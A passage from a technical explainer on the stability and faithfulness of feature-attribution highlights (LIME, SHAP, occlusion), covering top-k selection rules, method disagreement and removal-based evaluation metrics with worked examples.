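where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For scores of 0.12 and 0.11 with σ = 0.02, *d* is 0.33. Four times as many samples in each run raise it to 0.55. Conti and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9, which requires a gap of about 2.7σ. Two scores that far apart would swap in about 3% of runs.

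Their main measure, *k*-stability, is the largest *k* for which the top *k* features are all at a distance of at least 0.9 from one another. This separation is unnecessary when a highlight colours every selected word the same, because readers don't see the order. The group version requires that distance only between each selected feature and each unselected one.

Conti and colleagues applied the group version to LIME's explanations of a random forest, using 50 inputs from each of four datasets. On Churn, a dataset about customers who leave a company, the top four features passed for about 30% of the inputs and the top six for about 60%. On Mobile, a dataset about phone prices, few explanations passed at any *k*.

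A longer top-k list can be more stable than a shorter one, because stability depends on the gap between the last score included and the first score left out. Suppose the scores are 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.05. The gap is 0.01 after the fourth score and 0.12 after the sixth, so the same number of samples could give a reliable top six but an unreliable top four.

The distance *d* is flawed when two features' scores vary by different amounts between runs. If the features have the same average score but one varies 12 times as much as the other, their curves overlap so little that *d* is about 0.91. That passes the threshold, even though each feature is equally likely to rank higher. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and have tested the measure only on tabular data.

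### Top-k lists with a stated error rate

Lenders in the United States have to tell rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision. For this reason, *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) looks for the *k* features with the highest Shapley values without estimating all the values precisely. The user sets a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every selected feature has a Shapley value no more than ε below the true *k*-th highest.

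The simple way to achieve this is to keep sampling until every feature's confidence interval is narrower than ε, but that wastes model runs on features that are obviously in or out of the top *k*. Among the features currently in the top *k*, SHAP@k finds the one whose interval has the lowest lower bound, and among the rest, the one whose interval has the highest upper bound. It stops when these two intervals overlap by no more than ε. Until then, one version of the method, SamplingSHAP@k, draws new samples only for these two features.

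Kariyappa and colleagues looked for the top four features with ε = 0.005 and δ = 10<sup>−6</sup>. On a German credit dataset with 61 features, SamplingSHAP@k reduced the average number of model runs from 397,607 to 27,982. On a dataset with 11 features, it reduced the average from 10,501 to 3,184, but running the model once on each of the 2,048 possible masks would have given exact Shapley values with fewer runs.

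*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) reports that its CMCS@K method needed 2,976 runs on average for a problem with ten features, compared with 3,723 for SamplingSHAP@k. Ten features have only 1,024 masks, so trying every mask would take fewer runs than either method. These methods become useful when there are too many features to try every mask, as in most texts.

The tolerance also weakens the guarantee. With ε = 0.01, either of the units that score 0.12 and 0.11 can take the last place, so the highlight may still change from run to run. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, object to this and test for the exact top *k*. They compare every selected feature with every unselected one and confirm the list only if all the comparisons are statistically significant.

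Their test accounts for the analyst choosing the top features after seeing the scores, which makes ordinary significance tests too optimistic. For a single close pair, it is equivalent to an ordinary test at half the error rate. Confirming that 0.12 is above 0.11 at the 5% level would take about 31 times as many samples.

Goldwasser and Hooker checked Shapley rankings for a neural network on another version of the German credit data. At the 5% significance level, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

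SPRT-SHAP and StableSHAP continue sampling until the top-k list passes a statistical test. Repeating an ordinary test after each new batch and stopping at the first success makes it more likely that the list passes by chance. SPRT-SHAP therefore uses a test that remains valid however often the analyst checks the results. When a pair of features fails, StableSHAP discards that pair's samples and draws a new, larger set.

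In trials with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 runs per input, the error rate stayed at or below the chosen level whenever the methods finished. However, on two of the five datasets, a version for LIME could not confirm an ordered top five within its sample limit. In that case, an analyst at least knows that the order is unsettled, which ordinary LIME output does not show.

### What more samples do not change

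These guarantees all concern the ranking that a method would give with unlimited samples. That ranking still depends on the settings.

Changing only the kernel width can change which words are highlighted. In the hypothetical phrase "not bad, fun", "not" and "bad" affect the rating as before, and "fun" adds 0.1 regardless of which other words are visible. An analyst can run all eight masks, so there is no sampling noise.

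| Weights | not | bad | fun | Top two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | not, fun |
| As in LIME's released code | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.11 | not, bad |

Both highlights are perfectly repeatable.

Kernel width also affects the noise. Narrowing the text kernel from 0.25 to 0.1 reduces the effective number of samples for a long text from about 3,300 to about 1,600. A user who wants stable scores may therefore prefer a wide kernel, but the scores then describe the model's behaviour further from the original input. Some researchers tune the width to balance stability against fit. Zhou and colleagues point out that tuning does not make the scores more stable at any given width.

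In the version of LIME that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the limit that each score approaches also depends on how much noise the analyst adds to the input. In their experiments, the scores settled with far fewer samples than their theory required, and faster when the added noise was small. However, their theory also shows that small noise may make the limit change more sharply between two similar inputs.

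For images, segmentation matters as much. The guitar neck in the earlier example scored 0.6 as one superpixel and 0.075 per piece when the analyst divided it into four. More samples would make the 0.075 estimate more precise but would not restore the 0.6. Finer segmentation also increases the effect of noise on the ranking. With coin-flip masks, the standard error of a score is about 2*s*/√*N*, where *s* is the typical error of the surrogate and *N* is the number of samples. Using more units often shrinks the scores but not this error, so the gaps between scores become smaller relative to the noise. In artificial data, Conti and colleagues also found that fewer ranks were reliable when they packed more features into the same range of importance.

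In their survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) use "stability" to cover changes in the explanation caused by repeated runs, small edits to the input and differences in the model. They note that a user who sees a changed explanation cannot tell which of these caused it. Repeating the run with new random masks and everything else fixed measures the sampling noise. Once the scores barely change between runs, changing one setting at a time shows how much the highlighted words or pixels depend on it.

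A ranking can pass all these checks and still be unfaithful to the model. For example, a program that highlights the first five words in alphabetical order would pass. Conti and colleagues note that a method has perfect *k*-stability if it always gives features the same arbitrary, distinct scores.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a known formula with five inputs, and it returned the same order in all 20 runs. They expected the input *x*<sub>1</sub> to rank above *x*<sub>2</sub>, but at the point they chose, the formula's slope is 10.9 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 11.3 for *x*<sub>2</sub>, so *x*<sub>2</sub> should rank higher if inputs are ranked by slope. The Jaccard index was perfect, but it only compares the runs with one another, so we can't tell from it which order S-LIME found.

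A faithful method can still produce an unstable ranking. "Superb" and "moving" have exactly equal effects in the classifier that needs only one of them, so a faithful method should give them equal scores. Sampling noise determines which word ranks first, so a one-word highlight will keep changing between runs no matter how many samples the analyst draws.

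## How scores are cut down to a highlight

A two-word highlight would show both "superb" and "moving" in every run. A tie therefore affects the highlight only when the top *k* includes some of the tied words but not others. The rule for cutting the list can change a highlight as much as the scoring method does, but researchers have studied it much less.

### Cutting inside the fit or afterwards

For text, LIME selects *K* words during the regression and refits the surrogate on them, so the scores in the explanation are the coefficients of a complete *K*-word model. Another approach is to score every unit first and then cut the list. LIME's Python package does this for photographs by fitting all the superpixels, then using a separate display function to keep five. Occlusion and RISE have to take this approach because they fit no surrogate.

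The two approaches give different numbers for "not bad overall", which the classifier rates 0.8. When the surrogate includes all three words and uses the proximity weights from LIME's released code, "not" scores 0.49 and the intercept is −0.06. If the analyst then keeps only the top word, the shortened surrogate predicts 0.43 for the full phrase and −0.06, an impossible rating, for any version without "not". Refitting with "not" alone changes its score to 0.44 and the intercept to 0.18, so the surrogate predicts 0.62 for the full phrase and 0.18 for any version without "not".

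The score of 0.49 is still correct as the coefficient of "not" in a surrogate that also contains "bad". But the reader doesn't see the score of "bad", so the displayed scores no longer add up to a prediction. The refitted scores do add up, but they include part of the effect of the words that LIME dropped.

Cutting the scores after the fit lets one fit serve every length. When Hase and colleagues tested LIME's explanations at four lengths, they used 996 model runs for the explanation and one more for each length. The lists are also nested, so the top three always contain the top two. Selecting words during the fit does not guarantee this. LIME's Python package switches to another selection method above six words, so asking for a seventh may change some of the first six.

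### Eight highlights from five weights

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the five-word review "Brilliant, overlong, warm, witty, tender", and an explanation method gives the words these scores, in order:

+0.40, −0.35, +0.10, +0.09, +0.08.

The table shows what the common selection rules would highlight.

| Rule | Setting | Highlight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest absolute values | *k* = 2 | brilliant, overlong |
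| Largest absolute values | *k* = 3 | brilliant, overlong, warm |
| Positive scores only | *k* = 2 | brilliant, warm |
| Positive scores only | *k* = 3 | brilliant, warm, witty |
| Share of the length | 20% of the words | brilliant |
| Score threshold | above 0.1 | brilliant |
| Share of the total absolute score | at least 80% | brilliant, overlong, warm |
| Contiguous span | two adjacent words with the highest sum | warm, witty |

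At *k* = 2, the first and third rows differ in their second word. Ranking by absolute value keeps "overlong", which has the second-largest effect. The positive-only rule replaces it with "warm", which has less than a third of that effect. Ribeiro and colleagues showed only positive superpixels because these suggest why the network might predict that a class is present. The order of the steps also matters, because an analyst who takes the two largest absolute values and then drops the negative ones has only "brilliant" left.

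At *k* = 3, ranking by absolute value puts the cut between "warm" at 0.10 and "witty" at 0.09. These scores differ by only 0.01, so sampling noise could reverse their order, whereas the cut at *k* = 2 falls in a gap of 0.25. Under the positive-only rule, the cut falls in a gap of 0.01 at both values of *k*.

A threshold avoids fixing the number of words, but one that suits one method may not suit another. For "not bad overall", a threshold of 0.1 selects "not" and "bad" from the occlusion scores, only "not" from the Shapley values, and all three words from RISE's averages, even though all three methods rank the words in the same order. Scores also tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so a fixed threshold usually selects a smaller share of a long text.

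*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proposes fixing the share of the total absolute score instead. In the five-word review, "brilliant" and "overlong" account for 74% of the total, and adding "warm" raises this to 83%. The rule works well when a few words dominate. In the 200-word review described at the start, with ten words at 0.03 and 190 at 0.002, reaching 80% takes 132 words, a highlight so long that few people would find it useful.

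The last row gives the strangest result, a highlight that omits both of the strongest words. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) defines a contiguous highlight as the run of *k* adjacent tokens with the highest total score. "Warm, witty" totals 0.19, while "brilliant, overlong" totals only 0.05 because its two scores nearly cancel. If the analyst added up absolute values instead, "brilliant, overlong" would have the highest total by a wide margin.

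### What the reader no longer sees

If every selected word gets the same colour, "brilliant" and "warm" look equally important, although one scores four times as high as the other. "Brilliant" and "overlong" seem to support the same verdict, although their scores have opposite signs. The reader also can't see that "witty" missed the top three by 0.01.

A top-k highlight also does not show how many words mattered. With k = 3, the highlight of "The acting is superb but the plot drags" would be "superb", "drags" and "but", with absolute scores of 0.55, 0.07 and 0.06. It would also be three words for a long review in which fifty words had equal effects.

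These losses matter to people who use explanations at work. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them described the set of top features as the most critical piece of information. But 19 also relied on the sign of each feature's contribution and 18 looked carefully at the order, neither of which a one-colour highlight shows.

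Part of this is easy to restore. LIME's text display fades each word's colour according to its weight by default, and Ribeiro and colleagues' bar charts use a different colour for each class. Near ties need something more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that even the top *k* scores should be distinctive instead of almost uniform, and it measures this with entropy. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is a unit's share of the total score, the entropy is

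−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

which is zero when one unit holds everything and reaches its maximum when all the shares are equal. For "brilliant" and "overlong" alone, with absolute scores of 0.40 and 0.35, it is 0.691 out of a possible 0.693. An analyst who computes entropy only from the selected words learns how similar they are to one another, but not whether the first rejected word was almost as strong.

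### How researchers have chosen k

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that *K* could vary between inputs, but they held it constant in their experiments and left exploring other values to future work.

Most later researchers also picked a number. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists several examples. Bastings and colleagues set k to 1 and 2, which suited a controlled experiment that looked for specific shortcut words. Jesus and colleagues showed fraud analysts 6 features. Camburu and colleagues counted a token as important if it scored above 0.1, but showed users 5 or 10 tokens. Krishna and colleagues used 11 words for news articles, and Ramnath and colleagues used 5 tokens in a study of a question-answering model.

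The figure of 11 is a quarter of the average text length in Krishna and colleagues' dataset. Eleven words would be all of an 11-word headline but only a tenth of a 110-word article. Pruthi and colleagues instead used 10% of each input, assuming that longer texts contain more important words. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of explanations for text summarisation, starts at *k* = 2 and allows larger values for longer articles. None of these rules uses the scores, so two texts of equal length get the same *k* even if one has a single decisive word and the other has twenty.

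Common practice may best explain many of these numbers. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed said they typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. Their answers are useful evidence of how much people are willing to read, but not of how many features affect a prediction.

*ADAG* (2026) reports a rare test of how the cutoff affects results. Its system marks the high-scoring tokens in example texts with double braces and gives the texts to an explainer model, which writes a description. The researchers tried *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with two types of cutoff and scored the descriptions automatically. The best cutoff was the highest percentile that still highlighted at least one distinct piece of text. These highlights were for a model, so people might need a different setting, but a similar test would work for any task with a measurable outcome.

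### Disagreement depends on k

Researchers who compare explanation methods also have to choose *k*, and the choice affects how much the methods seem to disagree. Krishna and colleagues define the feature agreement of two explanations as

(number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*.

Their stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

Feature agreement tends to rise with *k* even if the scores are meaningless. One of Krishna and colleagues' datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features, and their main comparison used *k* = 5. Any two lists of five share at least three features, so feature agreement is at least 0.6. Random lists would average 0.71, and at *k* = 7 feature agreement is always 1.

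Rank agreement avoids this problem because two random orderings of seven features would have an average rank agreement of 1/7, or 0.14, at every *k*. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement between methods fell as *k* grew. It fell because the methods agreed more about the first places than about later ones.

For the news articles, with *k* = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings of a 44-word text would give about 0.02. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. Both scored the same superpixels, so they had far fewer ways to differ than methods that score individual pixels. The pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

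### A k that varies by sentence

Kamp and colleagues tested the effect of *k*, then tried to derive *k* from the scores. They used e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI sentence-pair dataset in which annotators marked the words that justify each label. The annotators marked four words on average, with a standard deviation of three.

Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, from ten random starting points and kept the version whose scores differed least from those of the other nine. They explained its predictions with six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two that multiply the gradient by the input.

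To compare the resulting highlights, they first calculate the relevance *r*(*w*) of each token, which is the share of methods that put *w* in their top *k*. Then

agreement@*k* = Σ *r*(*w*) / (number of tokens with *r*(*w*) > 0),

averaged over all sentences. Leaving out tokens that no method selected keeps the score from rising just because every method ignored the same filler words.

If two methods select four tokens each and share two, the calculation covers six tokens. The two shared tokens have a relevance of 1 and the other four have 0.5, so agreement@4 is 4/6 = 0.67. Two methods that share nothing score 0.5, the minimum for a pair. A score of 0.6 therefore indicates less overlap than it seems to, because two lists of equal length reach it by sharing only a third of their tokens.

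With a fixed *k*, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most with each other, especially on short lists. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient-times-input agreed least. Agreement rose as *k* increased for all but the closest pairs. The two perturbation methods also matched the human annotations better than the gradient methods did. Krishna and colleagues had found closer agreement among gradient methods than among perturbation methods on text, but they used a different model and task, and Kernel SHAP instead of Partition SHAP.

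For the variable *k*, Kamp and colleagues treat the scores along a sentence as a curve and select its peaks. A token counts as a peak if

1. it scores higher than both of its immediate neighbours, and
2. it scores above the sentence's average.

In "The acting is superb but the plot drags", the average score is about 0.07. "Superb" is the only peak above that average, so the peak rule sets *k* to 1. A fixed *k* of 2, chosen from positive scores only, would wrongly add "but", which scores 0.06 and comes right after "superb".

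The rule can skip a high-scoring token beside a higher-scoring one and select a lower-scoring token elsewhere in the sentence, so its selection can differ from the *k* highest scores. Kamp and colleagues see this as an advantage, since neighbouring tokens often belong to the same phrase. But two adjacent tokens cannot both be peaks, so the rule cannot highlight both words of "not bad", even when the classifier's prediction depends on both.

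On average, the peak rule selected 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Kamp and colleagues describe this range as close to the human average of four, but the Integrated Gradients figure is almost twice that average.

Agreement improved slightly. The table shows the gain over each fixed *k*, which Kamp and colleagues report as a sum over pairs of methods.

| Fixed *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
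| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

There was no gain above *k* = 5. Some of the improvement probably came from the longer lists, because agreement for these methods rises with *k* anyway. The peak rule is still useful for unannotated data, since it gives a plausible length without guesswork.

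Agreement between methods does not show that a highlight is faithful to the model. LIME and Partition SHAP both hide words and record the model's output, so if the model reacts strangely to gaps, both can highlight the same wrong words. Agreement with people measures plausibility, and annotators may mark four words when the model used more or fewer.

### Words or phrases

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens later asked why the methods disagree, and found in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) that methods often select different words from the same phrase. Of 1,963 two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951. In 899 of those 1,951, gradient-times-input selected the determiner. A token-by-token comparison counts this as disagreement, even though both methods point to the same phrase.

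They therefore used a parser to divide each sentence into short phrases, and counted a phrase as selected if the method had selected any token in it. With the peak rule, average agreement was 0.61 for tokens, compared with 0.54 for random selections, and 0.69 for phrases, compared with 0.57. The margin over chance therefore appeared larger for phrases (0.12) than for tokens (0.07).

This comparison favours phrases too much. The random selections used a fixed *k* of 4, while the peak rule usually selects more tokens and spreads them over more phrases. In a later test, Kamp and colleagues used a fairer baseline, which shuffles each method's own scores within the sentence and applies the peak rule again. Averaged over the six methods, these baselines are about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The lead over chance is then about 0.03 for both, so most of the apparent advantage of phrases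 disappears.

The shuffled scores also exposed a weakness in the original rule. Integrated Gradients agreed more with a shuffled copy of itself (0.60) than with any other method (at most 0.59). Kamp and colleagues attribute this to its high *k*. They raised the threshold from the average of all scores to the average of the positive scores, which reduced Integrated Gradients' selection from 7.3 tokens to 3.5. With the new threshold, every method scored above its shuffled baseline on both tokens and phrases.

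Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that agreement can still be indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a result is more likely to be correct if methods that work in different ways reach it. They add that some methods agree by design, which makes it hard to choose a fair set of methods. Four of their six methods use gradients, so an error shared by those four would make the majority wrong.

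Whether phrases are the right unit also depends on the task. For sentence pairs, it may not matter whether a method highlights "the" or "ships". But in a film review, a method that highlights "film" in "terrible film" misses the word that expresses the opinion, and counting phrases would hide the error.

### Choosing the highlight by removing it

Chrysostomou and Aletras use the model's output to choose the length. Their procedure for one input is as follows.

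1. Score all the tokens with one method.
2. Mask the highest-scoring token, then the top two, and so on up to a maximum length, and run the model each time.
3. Measure how far the predicted class probabilities move from those for the full text.
4. Keep the length that moves them furthest.

For "not bad overall", removing "not" lowers the rating by 0.7, from 0.8 to 0.1. Removing "bad" as well raises it to 0.5, so the total fall is only 0.3. Removing all three words also gives 0.5. The procedure would therefore highlight only "not".

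Researchers can use the same comparison to choose the scoring method, by masking each method's top *k* tokens in turn, or to choose between separate tokens and a contiguous span. Chrysostomou and Aletras used it to choose among six scoring methods, including LIME, on four datasets: film reviews (SST), news topics (AG News), reports of clinical trials (Evidence Inference) and reading comprehension (MultiRC). They limited the highlight to 10% of the text for the clinical reports and 20% for the others.

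When the procedure chose only the length, the average length of the highlights fell from 20% of the text to 15 or 16% on three datasets, and from 10% to 7% on the clinical reports.

The researchers evaluated the highlights with two measures. Comprehensiveness is based on how far the model's confidence falls when the highlight is removed, and sufficiency is based on how much confidence remains when only the highlight is kept. They rescaled both to a range of 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table compares using the best fixed settings for each dataset with choosing the method, length and type separately for each input.

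| | SST | MultiRC | AG News | Evidence Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness, best fixed settings | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness, chosen per input | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Sufficiency, best fixed settings | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Sufficiency, chosen per input | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Comprehensiveness rose on every dataset, but the procedure selects highlights by almost the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures. A search for the largest change after removal should find larger changes than a fixed rule does. Sufficiency is a more independent check, and it fell on all four datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute this drop to the shorter highlights.

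Choosing only the scoring method, with the length and type fixed, gave a better balance. Sufficiency reached 0.44 on AG News, above the best fixed settings, and was within 0.04 of them on the other datasets. The fixed settings had an advantage because the researchers picked the best ones after seeing the results, which a user with a new dataset cannot do.

The procedure can also select tokens that carried little evidence, because masking them may leave an especially strange text and so change the output a lot. Each candidate length requires another model run, so for long texts Chrysostomou and Aletras tested lengths in steps of 2% of the tokens. This made the search about seven times faster, with similar results.

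People still choose the maximum length, which can determine the highlight. For the review "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed limit of 20% allowed only "incredibly". When the researchers raised the maximum to 40% and let the procedure set the length and scoring method, it highlighted "incredibly dull".

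## Testing whether a highlight is faithful

People cannot tell whether a highlight is faithful by looking at it, even if "incredibly dull" looks like a better highlight than "incredibly". Lyu and colleagues point out that people do not know which words a model used, and would not need an explanation if they did. Knowing the correct label does not help either, because an explanation should also work for the model's mistakes. Many researchers therefore test a highlight on the model, by hiding either the highlighted words or everything else.

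### Keeping the highlight or removing it

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for the full input, and let *H* be the set of highlighted units. The two standard measures are

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*H* alone),

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *H*).

Low sufficiency is good because it means the model stays confident when it sees only the highlight, while high comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence without it. Lyu and colleagues trace the popularity of the two measures to a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues.

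For "not bad overall", which the classifier rates 0.8, the possible highlights score as follows.

| Highlight | Rating of the highlight alone | Sufficiency | Rating without the highlight | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| overall | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| not, bad | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| not, overall | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

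"Not" and "bad" together have perfect sufficiency, but their comprehensiveness is less than half that of "not" alone. Removing only "not" leaves the negative phrase "bad overall", while removing both words leaves a neutral one. "Not" and "overall", the pair that LIME's default settings selected, also have higher comprehensiveness than "not" and "bad", although "overall" has no effect on the classifier. Even this word has the best sufficiency of the one-word highlights, because the classifier rates it 0.5 and rates the other two words lower.

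Comprehensiveness is more useful when the evidence is redundant because, unlike sufficiency, it penalizes a highlight for omitting other evidence that would also have been enough to produce the prediction. The classifier from earlier that needs either "superb" or "moving" rates "superb and moving" 0.9, and would rate it 0.5 if both words were removed. Highlighting only "superb" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, but a comprehensiveness of 0, because "moving" keeps the rating at 0.9 when "superb" is removed. Highlighting both words raises comprehensiveness to 0.4.

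### Several lengths at once

Both measures depend on *k*, so researchers often average them over several lengths. Hase and colleagues highlight 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. In a hypothetical 40-word review that a classifier rates 0.90, the calculation might look like this:

| Words in the highlight | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the highlight alone | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 | |
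| Sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Rating without the highlight | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.40 | |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The negative value means the classifier is more confident about half of the review than about the whole, perhaps because the other half contains some criticism. Negative values are common. LIME's highlights had an average sufficiency of −16 percentage points for BERT models that answered questions about clinical trials.

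Averaging over lengths stops researchers from reporting only the length at which their own method scores best, but it can also favor the wrong method for a particular use. Suppose method A has a comprehensiveness of 0.30, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.40 at the four lengths, and method B has 0.10, 0.22, 0.50 and 0.70. B has the higher average, 0.38 against 0.36, but A is better at two and four words, which are the lengths a reader is likely to see. Someone who plans to show four words should therefore compare the methods at that length.

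For images, researchers usually plot a curve over the whole ranking, as Petsiuk and colleagues did for RISE. For the deletion curve, the analyst starts with the full picture, hides pixels from the highest score down, and records the class probability after each step. A small area under this curve is good. For the insertion curve, the analyst starts with everything hidden and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

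The two curves don't require choosing *k*, but they can give conflicting evaluations of the same ranking. The table applies both to the words of "not bad overall", with the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1.

| Ranking | Ratings during deletion | Area | Ratings during insertion | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, bad, overall | 0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.58 |
| not, overall, bad | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.42 |

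The second ranking puts a word with no effect ahead of "bad", yet it scores better than the first on the deletion curve. It scores worse on the insertion curve.

Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) plots how often a deletion changes the predicted label instead of how far the probability falls, so in its tables a larger area under the deletion curve is better.

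### Models with known answers

These measures only show what happens when the analyst hides words. A stricter test uses a model whose important words are already known. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each classifier to at most ten words for any one review. They then used LIME to select *K* = 10 words and measured recall, the share of the words the classifier used that appeared in the explanation. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of classifier on both sets of reviews.

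This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words in a simple model, but *K* was set using knowledge of how many words the classifier used. With *K* = 5, recall could not have exceeded 50% for a review in which the classifier used ten words. Recall also doesn't account for wrong words. If the classifier used only four words and LIME listed those four and six others, recall would be 100% even though most of the highlighted words were irrelevant. Someone explaining a neural network doesn't know how many words it used, so they can't set *K* this way.

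The main perturbation method compared with LIME in the test was a greedy procedure that removed the most influential word, then the next, until the predicted label changed or it had removed ten. It did much worse than LIME on decision trees, where changing one word at a time often has no effect on the output. The stopping rule also limited its recall. If the label changed after three removals, the list had only three words, so recall could be at most three out of ten.

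Recall does not measure the size of the scores, which Ribeiro and colleagues tested separately. They declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy and labelled a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features. A simulated user then tried to identify such predictions from the explanation alone. With LIME, this user deleted the untrustworthy words from the surrogate and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME did better than every alternative for all four types of classifier on both datasets.

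The greedy procedure and random selection had little chance of scoring well. They supplied no weights, so their simulated user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. If each of ten listed words has a 25% chance of being untrustworthy, about 94% of lists contain at least one. The comparison with a gradient-based method was fairer because its simulated user also checked whether the approximation's prediction changed.

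### Planted shortcuts

An experimenter can test a highlight for a neural network, which has no list of coefficients to check against, by arranging the training data so that the network has to use particular words. Bastings and colleagues developed this approach for text in 2022, as did another group working at the same time. Lyu and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps.

1. Break the link between the original text and the labels, for example by assigning the labels at random.
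2. Add a shortcut that matches the new labels perfectly. For example, change every article to "the" in texts labelled positive and to "a" in the others.
3. Train a model, check that it classifies perfectly, and see how highly each explanation method ranks the shortcut.

Nothing else in the text predicts the label, so a model that beats chance on new texts must be using the articles. The correct highlight is therefore known, however complex the network is. The test also resembles a real problem, since developers want explanations to reveal accidental shortcuts in their data.

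The choice of units can determine how well a perturbation method does on such a test. Suppose a review contains eight copies of "the" and one copy is enough to trigger the model's shortcut. Occlusion that hides one token at a time leaves seven copies in place, so every "the" scores about zero. LIME's text version treats all eight copies as one unit and hides them together, so it can find the shortcut. Occlusion would find it too if it hid every copy of a word at once.

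The known answer can also be wrong. A model that outputs "negative" whenever a text contains "a", and "positive" otherwise, would classify every text correctly without using "the". A faithful method would then give "the" a score of zero on a positive text, and the test would count this as a failure. The experimenter can rule this out by deleting "the" from positive texts and checking that the model's output changes.

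The experimenter again knows in advance how long the highlight should be, which a reader with an ordinary review does not. Lyu and colleagues regard known-answer tests as sanity checks, because a method that finds one decisive word may still fail when a model combines weak evidence from fifty words.

### Does removal favour perturbation methods?

A test that hides words and measures the change in the output repeats what a perturbation method does to produce its explanation. Lyu and colleagues object that such a test treats one explanation method as the truth and grades the others by how closely they resemble it. They cite a proof by Ju and colleagues that a popular metric, which averages these changes in output, reduces to leave-one-out when the number of features is limited.

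If a highlight contains only one word, its comprehensiveness is that word's occlusion score. The word with the highest occlusion score therefore has the highest comprehensiveness by definition, and no other method can score higher than occlusion at *k* = 1.

Longer highlights weaken this advantage. For a long review that contains both "superb" and "moving", occlusion gives both words a score of zero and would highlight two filler words instead. Comprehensiveness at *k* = 2 reveals this mistake because hiding "superb" and "moving" together lowers the rating by 0.4. Huang and Chan suggest that Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token's representation at a time, should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that use probabilities. The same example shows that this holds for single tokens but not always for sets of tokens.

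Experiments show a large gap between perturbation-based and gradient-based explanations, but they don't show what causes it. Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Integrated Gradients on ten BERT models per dataset, allowing about 1,000 model runs for each explanation. LIME hid words by changing the attention mask, and the test hid them in the same way. On the five datasets they report in full, LIME's comprehensiveness was between 16 and 48 points higher. LIME may have found more of the words that the models used, or it may have benefited from being fitted to how the models react when words are hidden this way.

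An analyst can partly separate these explanations by testing with a different replacement rule, such as scoring words by deletion and then testing the highlight with MASK tokens. A highlight that does well only under the rule that produced it probably reflects the model's reaction to the gaps. But if the user wants to know what happens when someone deletes these words, a deletion test is appropriate even though it resembles the method.

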